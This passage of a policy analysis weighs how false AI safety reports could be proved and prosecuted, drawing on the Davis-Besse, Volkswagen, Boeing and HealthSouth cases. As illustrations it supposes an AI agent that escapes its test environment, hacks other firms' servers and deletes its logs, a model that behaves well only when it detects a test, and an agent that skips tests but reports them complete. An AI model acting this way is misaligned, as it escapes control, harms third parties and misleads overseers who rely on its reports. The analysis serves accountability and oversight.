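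The June discussion draft would have blocked state laws on AI development more broadly, but only for three years. Anthropic's draft covered much the same areas as the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite the preemption wording, which it conceded was "not precise enough", after critics objected. In its June framework, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only narrowly, and only if it enacted a rigorous federal system.

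Moran's bill has no preemption clause, so the state bans would remain. But the bill would stop states from using the information in a federal incident report to bring an enforcement action against the developer. California could still punish a false statement to its own officials, though it would have to prove the case with other evidence.

### An incident report that leaves out the worst part

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment during a routine coding exercise. Over nine hours it breaks into servers at three other companies, then deletes the logs of what it did. The head of security reconstructs all of this from a backup and then writes to the Commerce Department: "During a test, the model accessed an outside server. We stopped it within an hour."

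If the letter is voluntary, as it would be under federal law today, the second sentence is the obvious crime. He knows that the model ran for nine hours, and the difference could easily affect whether officials warn other possible victims. The first sentence is true but incomplete. A prosecutor could argue that it implies there was only one server, but that argument would be easier to make if the department had asked how many there were. Leaving out the deleted logs is probably legal, because no federal law requires him to mention them.

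The FRONTIER Act would require a report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, including the reason the event qualifies as one. Qualifying events include loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the deleted logs showed deception that met this test, he would have hidden information the law specifically required him to report, and a concealment charge under section 1001 could succeed. The bill's own ban on false impressions would not apply to an incident report. The government could still argue that such an incomplete report does not satisfy the duty to report, and violating that duty carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

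Under Moran's bill, assuming the department had designated the model, the letter would fall far short of a detailed description. If the company took 30 days to correct it, the maximum penalty would be $60 million. The clause on using reports as evidence would make the criminal case against the company harder to bring, but prosecutors could still charge the head of security.

If he wrote the letter on the first afternoon and honestly believed it, he would not be guilty under section 1001. If the letter was voluntary, he would also generally have no duty to correct it when he found the backup. Moran's bill requires supplemental reports as new material information becomes available, so staying silent about the backup could be a violation. The FRONTIER Act lets companies amend their reports "as necessary" but is less clear about whether they must.

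### No known prosecution

As of December 2026, federal prosecutors are not publicly known to have charged any AI company over a false safety report. The lack of charges is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, because the compulsory reporting system lasted only about a year and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot demand the internal records that would expose a lie. The public also rarely sees what companies tell the government, so outside groups like the Midas Project can't compare those statements with the companies' published documents.

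## Are false safety reports punished in practice?

Federal prosecutors have won convictions over false technical statements to safety regulators, mostly when internal records showed that the defendant knew the truth. Those convicted were usually engineers and middle managers, while the companies settled. Juries have acquitted defendants who could plausibly say that colleagues had kept the facts from them.

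### The Davis-Besse letters

In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned operators of some US reactors about cracks in the nozzles, the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor. A broken nozzle could shoot out of the reactor's lid and let coolant escape. The NRC wanted operators of the highest-risk plants to inspect every nozzle by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The operator of Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, wanted to keep it running until it stopped to refuel in April 2002.

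The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, sent the NRC a series of letters arguing that past inspections had found no leaking nozzles. The 1996 inspection mattered most because the company calculated that a crack that began just after it would take seven and a half years to become dangerous. The forecast that the plant was safe therefore depended on a claim about what inspectors had seen in 1996.

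A government expert later reviewed the inspection videos. The table compares his count with the company's, using figures from the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen*, which the NRC (2010) attached to a legal filing.

| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had viewed, out of 69 | Nozzles visible on the video | Nozzles visible well enough for the NRC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
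| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The NRC let the plant run until February 16, 2002. During the shutdown, one of the cracked nozzles moved, which led workers to discover by chance that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the carbon steel of the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick was left.

In January 2006 a grand jury charged three people under section 1001: David Geisen, an engineering manager; Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had led the 2000 cleaning; and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had assembled the company's answers. Although federal rules required the company to give its written answers under oath, prosecutors did not have to rely on perjury. Section 1001 let them charge the people who had prepared the answers, whether or not those people had sworn to them.

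#### Proving what the engineers knew

Geisen admitted at trial that statements in the letters were false but said he had not known it at the time. The government's evidence against him included:

- emails from a colleague, Prasoon Goyal, about past inspections and the need for better access to the reactor's lid
- a June 2001 memo, approved by Geisen, which acknowledged that deposits had impeded the 2000 inspection
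- a form on which he had lifted a restraint on restarting the reactor, writing that workers would clean off all the deposits first, which they did not
- an investigator's notes, which recorded Geisen saying that he had watched the inspection videos in August 2001

The appeals court thought the case against Geisen was perhaps strongest on a letter with photographs, because he had written the captions himself. One caption said that someone had "verified" that a pile of acid deposits was not active or wet. Geisen told investigators that an engineer had told him this, but the engineer testified that Geisen had never consulted him about it. At trial Geisen attributed it to a conversation with Siemaszko, who was repeating what somebody else had said.

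The evidence against Siemaszko included Goyal's repeated objections to his drafts. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Siemaszko* (2010), Siemaszko first wrote that the 2000 inspection had covered 95% of the nozzles. Goyal questioned the figure, Siemaszko changed it to "majority" and then to 90%, and Goyal objected again. Goyal, who ran the 1996 inspection, also testified that he had told Siemaszko he had not seen all the nozzles that year.

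Juries convicted Geisen and Siemaszko on three counts each. The jury that convicted Geisen acquitted Cook on the same day, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information* and the appeals court's opinion. Juries do not give reasons, but Cook was an outsider who relied on the engineers for the facts, and he had deleted the 90% figure after Goyal complained.

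#### Light sentences and a divided agency

Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine, the NRC (2009) reported.

The company avoided prosecution by admitting that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. It also agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects such as a wetlands restoration. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. A penalty that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that expects to escape detection some of the time still profits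 on average. Repairs and replacement power for the damaged reactor cost far more, about $600 million, according to Claims Journal (2008), which also noted that prosecutors charged none of the company's senior executives.

The NRC had separately barred Geisen from work at the plants it regulates, and he challenged the order before a three-member board within the agency. The NRC's staff had to show only that he more likely than not knew his statements were false. Two members found that the staff had not shown this, even though a jury had already convicted him under the stricter criminal standard. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) recounts that the majority gave no weight to the investigator's notes about the videos because the notes conflicted with the other evidence of what Geisen did that August. The third member thought the staff had proved its case. The agency's commissioners upheld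 the majority's decision but wrote that the outcome "plausibly could have been different".

The trial judge had also called it a close case. This is discouraging for anyone trying to prove a lie about AI safety, since few companies will leave behind videos of the inspection, a colleague's written objections and a signed memo.

Prosecutors have also used section 1001 against employees of much smaller organizations. In a case the Sixth Circuit decided in 2001, two employees of a Kentucky water district had been convicted for falsified measurements of the water's cloudiness. They had sent the reports to a state agency, but federal law also regulates drinking water.

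### Volkswagen's emissions filings

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must apply to the Environmental Protection Agency for a certificate that the model meets emissions limits. Volkswagen obtained certificates for hundreds of thousands of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

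Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring exhaust while driving the cars. The company offered false explanations for more than a year and admitted the deception in 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its next models.

Prosecutors could more easily prove that the false statements were deliberate in the Volkswagen case than in the Davis-Besse case. Software that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it is hard to explain as an honest mistake, and prosecutors also had internal emails and a cooperating engineer. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal fine. The obstruction charge was for destroying documents after employees learned that an investigation was coming.

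James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped develop the software that cheated emissions tests, received 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who managed the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators about the cause of the excess emissions, received seven years. Both pleaded guilty to conspiracy, so no American jury had to decide what they knew. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

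The AI equivalent would be a model that its developer had deliberately trained to behave well only during safety tests. A model might also learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. The developer's report could then be as wrong as Volkswagen's filings, but the developer would not be lying unless someone at the company knew.

### Boeing and its chief technical pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left MCAS out of its report on required pilot training, relying on what Boeing had told it.

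Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the FAA on training. In a November 2016 chat, he told a colleague that MCAS was behaving wildly in the simulator at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that this was when he learned MCAS operated in a much wider range of conditions than he had told the FAA, and that he hid this.

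The quote also helped the defense, because a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was describing a faulty simulator. Prosecutors also had to prove more than a false statement to an agency, because they tried him for wire fraud, on the theory that he had schemed to cheat the airlines that bought the planes. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

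In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA. Boeing admitted this and accepted responsibility in an agreement that postponed prosecution, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). A jury later acquitted the only one of the two employees to stand trial.

The case against the company took five more years. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the main steps:

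- In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud.
- In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December.
- In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and in November the judge dismissed the charge.

The final agreement requires Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, a mix of fines, compensation for families and spending on safety and quality (Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor said he had no authority to refuse the dismissal, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2026 that it could not review the merits of the dismissal, and in May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026). The Justice Department can still revive the charge if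 Boeing breaks the new agreement.

### A chief executive who certified false accounts

The closest test of SB 1047's original idea comes from finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was willful.

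Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under this rule. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Several of its former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty and testified that he directed the fraud, and one of them had secretly recorded him. Scrushy's lawyers said his subordinates had deceived him and were blaming him to shorten their own sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts it considered.

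In 2009 an Alabama judge in a shareholders' lawsuit over the same fraud found Scrushy responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Geisen had the opposite results, a criminal conviction and a win under the civil standard. People can disagree about whether evidence shows what somebody knew, whatever the formal standard of proof.

Weston Smith, one of the chief financial officers, pleaded guilty to false certification and other charges and was sentenced to 27 months. He initially balked at certifying the accounts in August 2002, when the new law took effect, but gave in and signed. He later went to the authorities. The certification requirement did not stop the false filing, but it seems to have helped break up the group hiding the fraud.

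### What separated convictions from acquittals

A damaging record was not enough by itself to convict. Prosecutors had Forkner's chat message and recordings of Scrushy, but both defendants offered an explanation that a jury could accept. The Davis-Besse records were more useful because they showed what the defendants had been told about the specific facts in dispute, and most dated from before the company sent the letters.

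The defendant's closeness to the false statements also mattered. Geisen wrote the captions and Siemaszko drafted the inspection figures, while Cook compiled what others gave him. Scrushy certified accounts that others had prepared. A senior executive who signs an AI safety certification would normally be in Scrushy's position, several steps away from the tests.

The convictions also largely concerned past or present facts, such as which nozzles inspectors had seen or what a car's software did. Forkner's case depended more on what he had failed to tell the FAA. But four well-known cases can't establish a rule, and guilty pleas are especially hard to interpret because defendants plead guilty partly to avoid a longer sentence.

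### How rare are these prosecutions?

Brookings suggested that replacing SB 1047's perjury clause with civil liability might not make much difference because perjury cases are rare, but it gave no figures to support that claim. The claim is believable for false testimony in court but too broad if it includes government forms. California prosecutors regularly add perjury counts to welfare fraud cases because people who receive benefits sign their eligibility reports under penalty of perjury. *Yim v. Barr* similarly involved two perjury convictions for lying to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

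These cases are much easier to prove than a lie about AI safety would be. A prosecutor can compare a benefits form with a pay stub, and the person who signed the form usually knows what she earned.

Counting perjury cases also understates how often the government punishes sworn lies. The count would omit the Davis-Besse prosecutions because they were charged under section 1001, even though the rules required sworn answers. It would also omit Scrushy's prosecution. Even a complete count would not show how likely an executive who lies is to be charged, because that depends on how many lies nobody discovers.

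### Does signing make people more honest?

A certification might work without any prosecutions if signing it made people more truthful. The most famous evidence for this has been discredited. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top instead of the bottom. They described two laboratory experiments and a field experiment at a car insurance company, where customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles.

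In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published six new experiments that found no such effect. One directly replicated an original laboratory experiment with more than ten times as many participants (1,235). In 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioral scientists, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Those studies were about where to sign, so their failure does not show that declarations are useless. Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who were playing a tax game for small sums. Ten of the oaths increased honest reporting, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Kettle and colleagues (2017) studied 627,242 real taxpayers in Guatemala, who saw short messages just before filing online. Some had to declare that they would be honest and others read about the penalties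 for lying, but neither message changed the average amount of tax declared. The Guatemalan study is closer to a corporate filing because the money was real, though reading a brief message on a screen is a weaker intervention than signing a statement that could lead to prison if false.

#### Studies of executives

In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top executives of 947 large American companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent financial reports. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied 688 of these companies and found that investors hardly reacted, whether or not the executives certified on time. Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies on the list and found that shares in those that certified early rose by about 0.3% to 0.6%. One explanation is that outsiders find a bank's finances unusually hard to judge, so they learn more from an executive's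 oath. That would also apply to AI developers. Both studies measured what investors believed, and investors can misjudge which executives are lying.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) came closer to measuring honesty. They found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounts less but did more to change the business itself to reach the figures they wanted, for example by cutting research spending. The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the act also brought in stricter auditing rules and the accounting scandals had made everyone more careful. Similarly, an AI company executive who had to swear that her staff had run every test in the protocol might shorten the protocol.

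Research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, as Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. For corporate crime, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) combined 58 studies and found little sign that punitive laws alone deter much, while regular inspections along with education looked more promising. If the same is true of AI companies, a state would deter more false reports by making them easier to detect than by raising the maximum penalty.

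### What would prove a lie about AI safety?

In the earlier hypothetical, a chief technology officer reports that her company completed all ten tests in its protocol, but it ran only seven. The next table lists the records a prosecutor would want and the equivalent evidence from the Davis-Besse case.

| What the prosecutor must show | Records at an AI company | Davis-Besse equivalent |
|---|---|---|
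| What the statement meant | The protocol in force on that date | The plant's written inspection procedure |
| That it was false | Logs showing when each test ran, on which version of the model, with the raw results | The inspection videos |
| That she knew | Messages to her, comments on drafts, approval records | Goyal's emails and the memo Geisen approved |
| That it could influence the agency | The agency's questions and its decision | The NRC's letter saying that it had relied on the company's answers |

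A company may test one version of a model in March, train it further and release another in May. If the test log does not identify the version, a prosecutor may be unable to show that the company never tested the version it released.

False reports are also harder to punish when AI agents run the tests and write the summaries. Suppose an agent skips three of ten tests and reports that all ten are complete. An executive who relies on that summary has made an honest mistake, and no engineer lied to her. The company's records would prove that the statement was false, but not that anyone knew it was. Rules requiring a named employee to check the agent's logs would at least make one person responsible for knowing whether the tests were run.

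#### The missing records

State laws do little to ensure that these records exist. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. The duty to keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years helps only a little, because if a report is false, its unredacted copy is false too. SB 1047 went further by requiring companies to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

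Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely learn from public information the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They argue that auditors need secure access to the models, the training process, records of how the company makes safety decisions, and the staff.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and according to the paper, neither of the top two levels is technically or organizationally feasible yet. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so its auditors may well be checking companies before anyone knows how to detect determined deception.

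Unlike auditors, prosecutors can get search warrants, offer lenient deals to witnesses and charge people who destroy evidence, as they did with Volkswagen. But they usually start investigating years later and can recover only what the company has kept.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. A statement that was true when it was written may later be false without anyone having lied, so reports should give the date and system version to which each claim applies.

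### Writing a statement that can be proved false

Laws and forms can make a lie easier to prove by requiring facts about completed work. A prosecutor can check little in a statement like "The model poses no unreasonable risk." It would be better to require a statement such as "Between March 3 and March 28 we ran tests 1 to 10 of protocol version 4 on the model we released on May 6, and test 8 stopped before it finished." A prosecutor could compare each part of that sentence with a log and find out if the company had run only seven tests.

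The form should also define its verbs. FirstEnergy told the NRC how many nozzles it had "viewed", which could mean a glimpse on a video or a proper inspection. An AI company could exploit "tested" in the same way, so the definition might require a test to have run to the end with the settings in the protocol.

Agencies still need forecasts of what a model might do next year. They can ask for these in a separate, unsworn section and have the executive certify the facts behind them. The Davis-Besse prediction concerned how fast a crack would grow. Prosecutors could show that the inspection behind the calculation had not covered what the letters claimed, so they did not need to show that the company had miscalculated.

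Precise questions also help expose omissions. The NRC asked each plant's operator to describe anything that had limited its view of the reactor's lid, so Davis-Besse's operator could not easily claim the deposits were irrelevant. An AI agency could ask for every test the company skipped, stopped early or repeated after a bad result, and for any written objection from staff.

Companies should have to keep test logs, raw results and drafts for longer than the time limit for bringing charges, generally five years under federal law. More than four years passed between the Davis-Besse letters and the indictment. A two-year rule would have let the company delete almost all the important records before then. Storing complete records of AI tests can be expensive, and some will contain dangerous information, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. A company could keep those records under tight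 security and give the agency a digital fingerprint of each file, so the agency could detect any later changes.

Finally, the form should have a space for the source of every claim, so that the executive must name a log, a report or a person when she signs. She can then show why she honestly believed a result that proved false, and she cannot choose someone to blame years later. Geisen gave two different accounts of who had told him that the acid deposits were harmless. If the caption had named its source, the NRC could have called that person in October 2001, while the reactor was still running.
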